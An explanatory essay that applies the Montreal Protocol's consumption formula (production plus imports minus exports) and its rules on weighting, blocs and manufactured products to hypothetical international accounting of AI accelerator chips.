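# Applying the Montreal Protocol's consumption formula to trade in AI chips

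## Why the ozone treaty counted trade, and how AI chips move between countries

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty that limits, and for most purposes now bans, a list of industrial chemicals. These chemicals drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Twenty-three states and the European Economic Community signed the treaty in September 1987, and it took effect at the start of 1989 (Gallagher, 1992, *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*). It now has 198 parties, meaning the states and blocs bound by it.

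The Protocol sets limits for each country using two measures, production and consumption. *Production* is the amount a country makes, minus what it destroys by approved methods or wholly uses up as raw material for other chemicals. *Consumption* is production plus imports minus exports in a year. Consumption in this sense measures supply to a country, so a drum of refrigerant counts the same whether it is still in a warehouse or has already been emptied.

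Governments could use the same kind of formula for AI accelerators, the chips designed for the calculations that train and run AI models, if they ever agreed to limit how much AI computing power each country acquires. No AI agreement known to be in force contains such a formula. Accelerators seem well suited to it because few countries make them and many want them, but they cross several borders before anyone uses them, and the formula would be accurate only if those imports and exports were counted correctly.

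### What the treaty controls, and why it counts supply

The treaty originally listed eight chemicals. Five were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used as refrigerants, foam-blowing agents and solvents, including the solvent chipmakers used to wash semiconductors. The other three were halons, which put out fires, notably in aircraft cockpits. The treaty weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage it does to ozone per kilogram relative to CFC-11. A kilogram of Halon-1301 counts as ten kilograms of CFC-11, and a kilogram of CFC-115 counts as 0.6.

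*International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989), a report for the US Department of Energy, sets out the treaty's first schedule. Production and consumption of the listed CFCs had to return to 1986 levels from July 1989, then fall to 80 percent of those levels by July 1993 and 50 percent by July 1998. For the halons, the schedule required only a freeze. Later meetings turned the cuts into a phase-out and expanded the list from eight chemicals to more than 90, according to *Contrasting Approaches* (Benedick, 1999), by the chief US negotiator, Richard Benedick.

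The treaty counts the supply of ozone-depleting chemicals, not their emission, even though emission is what harms the ozone layer. McDonald explains that less than 2 percent of the chemicals escaped during manufacture, while most escaped during use, testing and disposal, from end users too scattered to monitor. Supply was practical to count because a handful of companies made the chemicals and customs officers could see them cross borders in bulk.

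Negotiators still had to decide at what point in the supply chain to count CFCs. A government can limit what its factories make or what stays in the country after imports and exports. These amounts are the same for a country that doesn't trade CFCs, but the large producers did trade them, so the choice became the longest dispute of the negotiation.

### Production or consumption

The European Community wanted to limit production. By the talks of December 1986, it already had a standstill on production capacity for CFC-11 and CFC-12, which its *Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1986) lists as a precautionary measure. The United States wanted to limit "adjusted production", which it defined as production plus bulk imports, minus bulk exports to other parties, minus the amount destroyed.

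In a letter that the United Nations Environment Programme circulated to delegates (UNEP, 1987), the US government gave three reasons for the formula. It would leave parties free to trade with one another, give some of the responsibility to countries that used CFCs but did not make them, and divide the burden more fairly than a limit on production alone. Each party would have to report only four totals a year, which the US government said would be easy because most countries could already obtain them.

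The European Community's representative called adjusted production too complicated to implement effectively, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the session in Vienna that February. Most of the other experts who gave a view favoured adjusted production or another control based on emissions.

By April the Community had a fuller case, recorded in UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the next session, in Geneva. "What was not produced, could not be emitted," its representative argued, and a CFC's effect on the stratosphere did not depend on which country it came from. He or she also argued that limiting supply would raise prices and encourage all users to switch to substitutes, while the market would allocate the remaining CFCs to those who valued them most. Production was also easier to police.

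The Community was right about the atmosphere. If you add up production plus imports minus exports for every country, the trade terms cancel because each export is another country's import, so world consumption in a year equals world production. The trade term determines how countries share what is left, which was what worried the Americans.

Robert Reinstein, a trade official who negotiated the control article for the United States, thought that limiting production alone would have given the Europeans "a lock on the global market". He explained why in an oral history published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. Europe exported about 40 percent of its output. Suppose its plants made 100 tonnes, of which 60 stayed in Europe and 40 went abroad. If a treaty cut production by 40 percent, Europe could keep its 60 tonnes and stop exporting, so the whole cut would fall on its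 foreign customers. A 40 percent cut in consumption would instead reduce Europe's own supply to 36 tonnes.

Small importing countries had the same fear as buyers. One expert at the February session warned that they might face higher prices or shortages if producing countries held back exports to supply their own users.

The Americans also had commercial interests. They had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so they could not make the easy first cut still available to countries that used them. Gallagher adds that US industry stood to lose most if the country kept regulating alone. Two negotiators for the United States, Benedick and Reinstein, later commented on the European side. Benedick (2005), in testimony to the US Senate, called the Community "the primary opponent of action", and Reinstein recalled Benedick's belief that it was protecting the British company ICI, which did not yet have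 substitutes to sell. The Community's stated reasons in the UN records were enforcement and efficiency, and those reasons hold up reasonably well whatever its motives were.

### How the negotiators came to cap both

At the April session the Community offered to control imports as well as production, and warned that it would have "extreme difficulty" in moving any further towards a limit on consumption, but it did so within days. According to Reinstein, he and a friend from the European Commission, who had both negotiated steel agreements, went out to dinner by the lake, drank too much beer and concluded that the only solution was to control both production and consumption. Neither could propose this because each had instructions to hold his position, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it. Both then called the idea interesting and promised to take it home.

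Reinstein told the story many years later and gets at least one date wrong, putting the original 50 percent cut at 1992, but documents from the time support the core of his account. UNEP credits the revised formula of April 1987 to proposals from Sweden and the Community, and reports that it "enjoyed wide acceptance". Under that formula, each country would first freeze its production and its imports, separately, at 1986 levels, which was close to what the Community had offered. Later it would hold both production and consumption to a set percentage of a past year's level. A subsequent UNEP draft defines consumption in the words of the final *Montreal Protocol*, "production plus imports minus exports of controlled substances". The treaty as signed dropped the separate freeze on imports and capped production and consumption from the start.

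The US Environmental Protection Agency opposed the compromise until the final session in Montreal, where Reinstein pushed it through over the agency's objections.

According to OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the official reason negotiators capped both production and consumption was to keep any one region from gaining a disproportionate commercial advantage. If only production were capped, a producing country could keep its output at home. A cap on consumption alone would let a country produce any amount as long as it exported the surplus, so the world total would depend on whether every buyer was also capped.

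Capping production country by country created a problem because chemical plants are uneconomical to run far below capacity. Reinstein put the minimum at about 70 percent. It made more sense to close plants one at a time and run the rest nearly full, even if those were in another country. The treaty therefore lets one party transfer production rights to another, as long as their combined output stays within their combined limit, and calls this industrial rationalization. Country-by-country caps would create the same problem for chips, whose factories also cost too much to leave half idle.

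### The path of one accelerator

Nvidia's engineers in California design the circuits for the kind of accelerator found in most large AI data centres. The design goes to the factory as data, so it does not appear in customs records.

The factory belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates most of the world's advanced accelerators. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies. Most of this work takes place in Taiwan, though TSMC also makes advanced wafers in Arizona. To work as an accelerator, a die needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it computing. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of these stacks, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. The stacks go to a packaging plant, usually in Taiwan, which mounts them beside the die on a common base,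 seals the unit and tests it.

If an accelerator counts as a finished, packaged unit, production happens at packaging, so the country that packages the chip is the producer, whoever designed it or fabricated the die. A die made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan counts as Taiwanese production.

Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then do much of the server assembly, in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and Southeast Asia. They mount the accelerators on boards, commonly eight to a server, or build them into a single rack of 72. After that, the accelerators cross borders inside computers, and whether the formula still counts them depends on a rule about finished products. The computer may go straight to the buyer or pass through a trading hub such as Singapore, Hong Kong or Dubai. The company that pays for it may be in a different country from the data centre.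 The United States hosts the largest share of the world's AI data centres, with China second and growing clusters in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia. A customer in yet another country may rent the machine over the internet, and customs offices don't record the rental.

China also has its own supply chain, in which Huawei designs accelerators and the Chinese company SMIC fabricates them. Chips that stay in China from fabrication to installation in a data centre would count as production, with no imports to add or exports to subtract.

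The double cap would affect countries differently for AI chips than it did for CFCs. In 1987, even the Europeans, who exported heavily, kept about 60 percent of the CFCs they made, so both caps constrained a large producer. Taiwan exports most of its finished accelerators, so a production cap would fall mainly on Taiwan and a consumption cap mainly on the United States and other buyers. In February 1987, a delegate from a developing country remarked that every term in the formula was zero for his country except imports. The United States would be close to that position for its most advanced chips, because packaging is concentrated in Asia.

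A production-only limit on AI chips would let whoever directs Taiwan's output decide which countries go short. Much of that power lies with American firms, which own the designs and place the orders, and with the US government, which licenses exports. Importing countries would therefore have the same reason to insist on a consumption figure that the Americans had in 1987. Negotiators would also have to settle Taiwan's position, because the largest producer has no seat at the United Nations and could not simply join a UN treaty as a state.

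### What AI treaty proposals count

Proposals for international control of AI are mostly based on something other than consumption. A chip registry records who owns each accelerator and where it is. A cap on holdings limits the stock of chips that a country or company may have at one time. A compute permit licenses an activity, usually a training run above a certain size.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* combines several of these in detail. It appears on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. Its article on training counts arithmetic operations. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require a report before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Its article on chips counts the computing capacity in one place, in units of one Nvidia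 H100, an accelerator from 2022. Any cluster above 16 units would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Two ordinary eight-chip H100 servers total exactly 16 units and would be exempt, but adding a third in the same building would bring all three under the rule. Each party would have 120 days to find and consolidate its clusters, and the new agency could demand custody records when chips move.

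The authors call their numbers best guesses. The more important difference from the ozone treaty is that these two articles deal with a stock of machines and what people do on them, whereas the consumption formula measures a flow, the number of units a country gained in a year.

Inspectors could still use the flow to check a registry. Suppose a country's production, imports and exports imply that 50,000 accelerators stayed there in a given year, but its registry shows only 45,000 new entries. Inspectors would then have 5,000 chips to investigate. Some may be in a warehouse waiting to be installed, and some may have left the country without an export record.

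## Calculating a country's consumption under the ozone treaty

Each year, every country in the Montreal Protocol reports how many tonnes of each controlled chemical it made, imported, exported and destroyed. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, uses these amounts to calculate the country's production and consumption of each group of chemicals, and compares the results with the country's limits. Article 1 of the treaty defines the terms, Article 3 sets out the calculation, and Article 7 lists what countries must report.

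### Filling in the forms

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III* contains the blank forms, which open with six yes-or-no questions. The first five are about whether the country imported, exported, made or destroyed any controlled chemical during the year, or traded any with a country outside the treaty. The sixth is about factory emissions of one by-product, which are not counted in the consumption figure. Officials fill in a form for each yes. Many countries only import, so their officials fill in one form.

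Under the instructions in the Ozone Secretariat's *Appendix I*, the official enters each chemical in metric tonnes for January to December, without weighting or deducting anything. The Secretariat does both afterwards and also separates blends. If a country imports 50 tonnes of R-410A, a refrigerant that is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125, the official can enter the blend and the Secretariat will record 25 tonnes of each. Only bulk chemicals count, so the official does not report the gas inside an imported refrigerator. Because countries file gross figures, the Secretariat can see whether a low total comes from low output or large deductions.

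Countries must file their data by 30 September, nine months after the end of the year it covers, and the parties have encouraged one another to file by 30 June. For 2023, 81 of the 198 parties filed by 30 June and 163 by 30 September, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2025). By late August 2025, all 198 had filed for 2023 and 112 had filed for 2024.

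### From factory output to production

The calculation starts with everything a country's factories made, excluding recycled material, which doesn't count as production. The Secretariat then subtracts the amount destroyed by approved methods and the amount used as feedstock, the treaty's word for chemicals wholly used up in making others.

The deduction for feedstock is large. In 2023, factories made almost 654,000 tonnes of chemicals that the treaty has phased out, including about 222,000 tonnes of CFCs. Feedstock accounted for 93 percent of the total. Yet the world's calculated production of CFCs that year was slightly below zero, because the formula subtracts both feedstock and the old stock that countries destroyed.

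When feedstock crosses a border, the Secretariat also leaves it out of the seller's export figure and the buyer's import figure. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and sells 40 of them to a foreign plant as feedstock. Its production counts as 60 tonnes because the formula already excludes feedstock. If the Secretariat subtracted the 40 tonnes again as an export, the country's consumption would be 20 tonnes, although 60 stayed in the country.

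The treaty makes a similar exception for methyl bromide, a pesticide, when countries use it to fumigate cargo against quarantine pests or before shipment. Sri Lanka's methyl bromide limit for 2023 was zero, and its reported consumption was 21.9 weighted tonnes. A correction to the import's stated use brought that down to zero, because all of it was for fumigating cargo.

The Secretariat then multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP) and adds the results within a group. The total is called a *calculated level* in the treaty. The five original CFCs form one group and the three halons another. OECD points out that limiting the group as a whole let countries replace the easiest chemicals first, which lowered the cost of the phase-out. For example, a country that gives up 6 tonnes of CFC-11, which has an ODP of 1.0, can consume 10 more tonnes of CFC-115, which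 has an ODP of 0.6. It can't consume more halons in exchange, because they have a separate limit.

In 2016 the parties added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Article 3 weights HFCs by their global warming potential, which gives totals in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The rest of the calculation stayed the same, so an agreement on AI chips could in principle use the same procedure with its own weights.

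### Adding imports and subtracting exports

Imports and exports go through the same two steps, weighting and then adding within the group. Consumption is then

C = P + M − X

where P is calculated production, M is imports and X is exports. Since 1993, exports to a country outside the treaty have not counted towards X, a rule that OECD describes as a way to make exporters persuade their customers to join.

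A hypothetical country makes two CFCs and imports a third, all three in the same group. In the year in question, it destroys none of them and uses none as feedstock.

| Entry | Tonnes | ODP | Effect on consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 made | 100 | 1.0 | +100 |
| CFC-115 made | 50 | 0.6 | +30 |
| CFC-12 imported | 20 | 1.0 | +20 |
| CFC-11 exported to parties | 60 | 1.0 | −60 |
| CFC-11 exported to a non-party | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
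| **Consumption** | | | **90** |

Production is 130, and consumption is 130 + 20 − 60 = 90. Subtracting all 70 exported tonnes would have given 80, the weighted amount that actually stayed in the country. The 10 tonnes exported to the non-party still count toward the exporter's consumption. If the country had also destroyed 5 tonnes of old CFC-12 by an approved method, production would have been 125 and consumption 85.

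The Secretariat rounds figures for CFCs to one decimal place. The rounding matters more now that the limit is zero, since 40 kilograms of CFC-11 would round down to zero.

### Baselines, periods and the two limits

Most limits in the control articles of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) are a percentage of what the country produced or consumed in a base year. For developed countries, the base year is 1986 for the original CFCs and halons, 1989 for the chemicals the parties added in 1990, and 1991 for methyl bromide. A country reports its base-year data once, and may give its best estimate if it lacks records.

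A mistake in a base year's figures affects every later limit. For HFCs, most developing countries have a baseline equal to their average consumption in 2020–2022, plus 65 percent of their baseline for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an earlier and milder replacement for CFCs. Nigeria's HFC baseline was 15.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and in 2024 it consumed 24.0 million, far above its limit. It then asked to correct its figures for 2020–2022. The treaty's compliance committee recommended the change, which would raise the baseline to 25.0 million and bring the same 2024 consumption within the limit. A country therefore benefits from finding overlooked imports in a base year, because they raise its later limits, whereas imports found in a later year only add to the consumption counted against those limits.

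Each limit applies to a twelve-month period, which at first ran from July to June. To switch to calendar years, the parties set an 18-month period, from July 1991 to December 1992, and allowed 150 percent of the 1986 level, which kept the annual rate the same. Under the control articles, a country can't carry an unused amount into the next period.

A country that makes the chemicals also has a separate limit on production. Suppose the invented country consumed 120 weighted tonnes and produced 125 in 1986, and the treaty freezes both. Its consumption of 90 is within the limit, but its production of 130 is 5 tonnes over. The original freeze let producers exceed their limit by up to 10 percent, here 12.5 tonnes, if the extra went to meet developing countries' basic needs or came from a transfer of production rights between parties. The extra 5 tonnes would be legal if they met either condition.

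While filing data online, officials can preview their country's calculated production and consumption beside its baseline and limit, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 7* guide to online filing. This should help them catch a misplaced decimal point, but it also shows anyone tempted to adjust a number how much they would have to change it.

### Importers, producers and traders

For a country that only imports, P and X are zero, so consumption equals imports. Most countries are close to this. In 2023, 168 parties reported imports and 44 reported exports. If an import-only country's customs service misses a shipment, the country's calculated consumption is too low by the amount in that shipment.

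China is the largest producer and exporter of HFCs. In 2023 its calculated production was 1,472 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and its consumption was 769 million. The difference, almost half its production, was its exports minus its imports, and counted toward the consumption of the countries that bought the HFCs.

The treaty caps production separately because a country can make more without raising its consumption if it exports the increase. With no imports, a country that makes 100 tonnes and exports 60 has a consumption of 40 tonnes, and its consumption is the same if it makes 1,000 tonnes and exports 960. The production cap matters most when some importing countries have loose limits or none, or fail to record their imports.

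Developed countries had a limit on HCFC consumption from 1996 but no limit on production until 2004. Under the schedule that OECD set out in 1997, developing countries faced no HCFC limit until 2016. Between 1996 and 2004, a developed country could therefore have built any number of HCFC plants without breaking the treaty's limits, as long as it sold the extra output to developing countries.

When negotiators added the production limit, they gave it an odd baseline. For developed countries, it is the average of two sums, one based on 1989 production and the other on 1989 consumption. Heavy exporters therefore got baselines below their past output, while countries with no factories got baselines above zero. The Holy See, for example, has an HCFC production baseline of 0.1 weighted tonnes, half its consumption baseline. If negotiators used the same average for accelerators, importing countries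 would hold production rights that most of them could use only by transferring them to a country with packaging plants, such as Taiwan.

A trading country that makes nothing, imports 200 tonnes and exports 190 has a consumption of 10 tonnes, the same as a country that imports 10 tonnes and keeps them. That figure is correct, but it doesn't show the 190 tonnes that passed through. It is also sensitive to errors in the trade records, since a 5 percent error in recorded exports would nearly double it or reduce it almost to zero. A hub for accelerators, such as Singapore, could likewise have a small consumption figure calculated from very large imports and exports.

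### How consumption can be negative

Timing can distort a trader's account even when every record is correct. If the 200 tonnes arrive in December and the 190 leave in January, with no other trade, consumption is 200 tonnes in the first year and −190 in the second. The total is 10, as it should be, but a country with an annual limit of 50 has exceeded it in the first year and cannot use the second year's negative figure to make up for it. An accelerator hub that received a large delivery just before New Year would have the same problem.

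Negative consumption figures are common in the Ozone Secretariat's tables. Azerbaijan produced no HFCs in 2023 and its consumption was −301 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so it exported slightly more than it imported and must have drawn on stock from earlier years.

Destruction has the same effect. The Secretariat subtracts a destroyed chemical in the year of its destruction, even if it was made decades earlier. In 2023, US production and consumption of CFCs were each −234.3 weighted tonnes. Costa Rica, whose HCFC production baseline is zero, had HCFC production of −0.09. A negative number means that the country destroyed or exported more than it made and imported that year, though it may still have some left.

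### When world consumption equals world production

Over the whole world, imports and exports cancel. If Σ stands for the sum over all countries, then

ΣC = ΣP + ΣM − ΣX = ΣP.

For this to hold, the exporter and the importer must both record each shipment, in the same year and as the same chemical. If the importer fails to record a shipment, the calculated world total is too low by that amount, and if the exporter fails to record it, the total is too high by the same amount. A shipment that leaves in one year and arrives in the next makes the total too low in the first year and too high in the second.

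Purchases by countries outside the treaty don't appear in ΣM, so if exporters could subtract sales to those countries, the members' total consumption would be less than their total production. Disallowing the subtraction prevents this. In the invented case, the 10 tonnes exported to the non-party still count toward the exporter's consumption. As long as members import nothing from non-members, their total consumption equals their total production, even if the treaty doesn't cover every country.

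That rule doesn't apply to HFCs until 2033, so they show what happens without it. In 2023, world production of HFCs was 1,730 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumption was 1,640 million. No country's consumption included the other 90 million tonnes or so, about 5 percent of production. Reported exports exceeded reported imports by 88 million tonnes, which explains nearly all of the difference. The Ozone Secretariat's table has no HFC figures for Saudi Arabia, Thailand or the United Arab Emirates, so exporters could subtract whatever they sold there while no importer added it. Mismatched records between countries that did report may account for some of the rest.

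Comparing world production with the sum of national consumption figures would be a useful check on accelerators, because a few packaging plants make most of them and production would be easier to count. If the plants' output came to 5 million units and national consumption figures added up to 4.7 million, inspectors would know that 300,000 were unaccounted for, though not where they were. Errors in opposite directions would still cancel, so a matching total would not prove that each country's figure was right.

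### The European Union as a single account

Trade between European Union members also cancels out. The treaty allows the members of a "regional economic integration organization" to meet their consumption limits jointly, and the EU is the only such organization. Under Article 7, it needs to report only its trade with countries outside the bloc.

Suppose country A makes 100 tonnes, ships 70 to its neighbour B and exports 10 to the rest of the world, while B imports 5 from outside the two countries. Calculated separately, A consumes 20 tonnes and B consumes 75. If they report as a bloc, the calculation is 100 + 5 − 10 = 95. The total is the same, but the bloc's calculation leaves out the 70-tonne shipment from A to B, so it doesn't show how much each country consumed.

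Production is still counted by country. In the 2023 tables, France and Germany have figures only for production, and the EU has figures only for consumption. The EU's HFC consumption was 63.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Its member states' production totalled about 5.4 million tonnes, so net imports from outside the bloc supplied nearly all the rest. The treaty also lets member states meet their HFC production limits jointly.

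For accelerators, this arrangement would remove a great deal of paperwork. A server shipped through Rotterdam to a Finnish data centre would count once, as an EU import, and nobody would have to record its movement between member states. But the account would not show which member states had the chips, and a limit on the EU as a whole would leave its members to divide the allowance among themselves.

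A change in the EU's membership also changes which shipments count as imports and exports. The United Kingdom now has its own consumption figures, so a tank of refrigerant sent from France to England is an EU export and a British import. When the United Kingdom was an EU member, the treaty's trade figures would have left that shipment out.

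## Choosing the unit and deciding whether a chip inside a server counts

A consumption figure for AI chips needs a unit that accounts for differences in computing power and a rule for chips that cross a border inside a server. The Montreal Protocol's method of weighting chemicals by their ozone-depleting strength suits chips well, but its rule on products would count most accelerators as consumption by the countries that build servers, regardless of who uses them.

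### Why a count of chips is too crude

People in the trade do not always agree on what a chip is. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*, a customs case about an Nvidia circuit board, Judge Lisa Wang (2026) noted that both sides used "GPU" (graphics processing unit) for both the processor and the whole board. Some accelerators have one large die in the package and others have two.

Counting packaged accelerators settles the unit, but their performance varies widely. Nvidia's B300 has about 25 times the rated performance of the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within US limits on sales to China. If each counted as one chip, a country could replace its H20 orders with the same number of B300s and get about 25 times the computing power with no change in its consumption.

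Weights like the ozone treaty's would solve this. A model's weight could be its performance divided by that of a reference accelerator, such as the H100, which the draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares already uses as a unit. If n is the number of chips of each model and w is the model's weight, the calculated level is

n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

and the result is in H100 equivalents. The formula for consumption then works as it does for chemicals, with production, imports and exports all in this unit.

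### Three ways to measure performance

The simplest measure is arithmetic speed, the number of calculations a chip can do per second on numbers of a given length, such as 16 bits. Another is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read data from its memory. Training a model depends heavily on arithmetic speed, while generating text often depends more on bandwidth, because the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters from memory.

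US export rules use a third measure, total processing performance (TPP). The *Annex* (2026) to a US tariff on chips gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The TPP formula doubles this figure because the industry counts each multiplication and addition as two operations. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the formula also multiplies by the bit length to put different formats on a common scale. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Extra speed from skipping zeros in the data doesn't count.

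The table applies all three measures to Nvidia accelerators, using published peak figures. The last three columns are weights relative to the H100.

| Model | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | TPP | Weight by speed | Weight by bandwidth | Weight by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 0.15 |
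| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| B300 | 2,500 | 8.0 | 60,000 | 2.53 | 2.39 | 3.79 |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, so which chip counts for more depends on the measure. The H200 is an H100 with better memory, and the two have the same TPP. Because the B300 is especially fast on 4-bit numbers, one B300 counts for more than three H100s by TPP but less than three by 16-bit speed.

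These differences can also reverse how countries rank. Suppose one country imports 10,000 H200s and another imports 20,000 H20s. By number of chips, the second country consumes twice as much as the first. By TPP, the second consumes 3,000 H100 equivalents and the first 10,000. By bandwidth, the second consumes 23,800 H100 equivalents and the first 14,300.

The ozone treaty has the same problem on a smaller scale. CFC-115 does less damage to ozone than CFC-11 but warms the climate more, with a global warming potential of 7,370 against 4,750. The parties could choose a weight because they knew which harm each limit was meant to reduce. An AI agreement aimed at large training runs would have good reason to use TPP, while one aimed at how many AI systems a country can run at once would need a unit that includes bandwidth.

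Negotiators could also calculate both totals and limit each. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a US export rule from January, is a precedent. It moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, while the B300 meets neither.

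The same rule adds up TPP across shipments, requiring an exporter to show that the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau is no more than half the total shipped to customers in the United States. Every chip of a given product has the same TPP, so this is equivalent to comparing numbers of chips. Weighting by TPP would matter only if the rule added different products together, as a national consumption figure would have to.

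Weighted totals are also less exact for chips than for chemicals. Two kilograms of CFC-11 do twice the damage of one. About seven H20s match one H100 in arithmetic speed, but they are not a perfect substitute for it, because together they have far more memory bandwidth and they lose time passing data to one another.

### Who sets the weights

The ozone treaty lists its weights in annexes, which the parties can revise by vote if they can't reach consensus. A change normally takes effect six months after countries receive notice, which is slow for chips because Nvidia releases new accelerators roughly every year. A formula such as TPP would give each new model a weight as soon as its specifications were known.

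A list also needs a rule for missing values. Where the treaty gives a range of ozone-depleting potentials, countries must use the highest value. But if a chemical has no listed global warming potential, the value is zero until the parties add one. Zero would be a bad default for accelerators, because the newest and most powerful models would be the most likely to lack a weight.

The TPP formula depends on what manufacturers report. The tariff annex requires importers to use the highest speed the manufacturer claims, so a manufacturer could lower a chip's weight by claiming a lower speed. Software can also change a chip's speed. The Nvidia boards in the case before Wang, made for mining cryptocurrency, ran more slowly on arrival than the buyer expected. After import, the buyer installed new firmware, downloaded from Nvidia, on every board, so a weight based on their speed at the border would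 have been too low.

The US export rule deals with part of this problem. An independent American laboratory must test at least a sample of the chips in every shipment to China before it leaves. The exporter must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. An agreement could require similar tests and base the weight on the fastest setting the hardware allows.

The formula would also need a minimum performance level for the chips it counts. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a card for gaming computers, has a TPP of about 5,300, or a third of an H100's. A million of them would add more than 300,000 H100 equivalents to a country's total, even if nobody used them for AI. Leaving them out would avoid this but would give buyers a reason to build AI clusters from gaming cards.

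### The point at which production happens

These calculations count production at packaging. If the agreement counted dies instead, those made in Arizona would become American production. If it counted finished racks, some production would count as Mexican. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), a ruling from March, concerns one such rack, the GB300 NVL72, which has 18 trays with four accelerators each. The trays come from Taiwan, and workers in Mexico install them in the rack and add cooling, power and network equipment. For tariff purposes, the agency still gave the rack's origin as Taiwan, because the trays do the essential processing and the work in Mexico does not turn them into a different article. An AI agreement could not simply take its definition of production from customs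 law on origin, which has a different purpose.

### What the ozone treaty does with products

Article 1(4) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* covers listed chemicals on their own or in a mixture, but not those "in a manufactured product". It still covers a chemical in a container used only to transport or store it, such as a refrigerant cylinder.

*Decision I/12A*, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, records how the parties distinguished bulk chemicals from chemicals in products at their first meeting. A chemical is still in bulk if someone has to transfer it to another container or a piece of equipment before using it. If releasing the chemical from its container is the intended use, as with an aerosol can or a fire extinguisher, the container is part of a "use system" and the chemical inside falls outside the definition of a controlled substance.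 Size makes no difference, so a bulk cylinder can hold as little as 0.4 kilograms, while the coolant in a large refrigerating plant is part of a product.

Suppose a factory imports a tonne of CFC-12, puts 200 grams into each of 5,000 refrigerators and exports them all. The tonne counts toward the consumption of the factory's country, not the country that buys the refrigerators. If a technician in the buying country later refills a refrigerator from an imported cylinder, that gas counts toward the buying country's consumption.

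The rule has practical advantages for chemicals. Customs officers don't have to work out how much gas is in each refrigerator, and the limit applies in the country where manufacturers choose the coolant and could switch to another.

Traders could abuse the exception by calling a chemical a product. Some mixtures had customs codes that described their function, and people wrongly treated them as products outside the treaty. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/7*, the parties clarified that a controlled chemical in a transport or storage container stays controlled "no matter which customs code" it has. They had already set a stricter rule for methyl bromide. The Secretariat's *Decision VIII/14* treats trade in it as bulk trade whatever the container.

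The treaty restricts trade in some products, but for a purpose other than measuring consumption. Annex D, adopted in 1991, lists goods containing the original CFCs and halons, including vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators, most aerosols, portable fire extinguishers and insulation boards. Parties that accepted the list had to ban imports of these goods from countries outside the treaty. The annex doesn't count the chemicals in these goods toward any party's consumption, so a party could import a CFC refrigerator from another party without changing its own consumption figure. The annex also has a column for customs codes, which the treaty text leaves blank.

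### A thousand chips in servers

An accelerator is already a manufactured product, so the closest equivalent to a bulk chemical is a packaged accelerator not yet installed in anything. It must be mounted on a board to work, much as refrigerant must be put into a refrigerator. Under the Montreal Protocol's rule, it would no longer count once it was inside a server.

A board on its own is harder to classify, because it does nothing until someone connects it to a computer. But Decision I/12A lists polyurethane prepolymer, a half-finished material for making foam, among its examples of products. By analogy, an accelerator would probably no longer be counted once it was on a board.

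Suppose country A packages 1,000 accelerators and exports them loose to country B. B builds them into 125 servers with eight accelerators each and exports the servers to country C, which installs them in a data centre. All three belong to the agreement, and each chip has a weight of 1. A's consumption is zero, because its exports cancel its production. B's and C's consumption depends on which countries count the chips inside the servers.

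| Who counts chips inside servers | B's consumption | C's consumption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the ozone rule) | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Both B and C | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Only B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the ozone rule, B gets no deduction for the servers it exports, so the 1,000 accelerators running in C count as B's consumption. The world total is still correct, so comparing it with world production would not reveal the error.

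Under such a rule, every chip in a server that Taiwan built for export would still count towards Taiwan's consumption, so it could build those servers only within its own limit. It could avoid this by shipping loose chips to assemblers in a country with a high limit or no limit. The United States would report very little consumption however many data centres it filled with imported servers.

Under the ozone rule, a government can at least influence which coolant a factory uses. A server assembler can't choose the accelerator in the same way, because the customer has ordered a particular one and intends to use it abroad.

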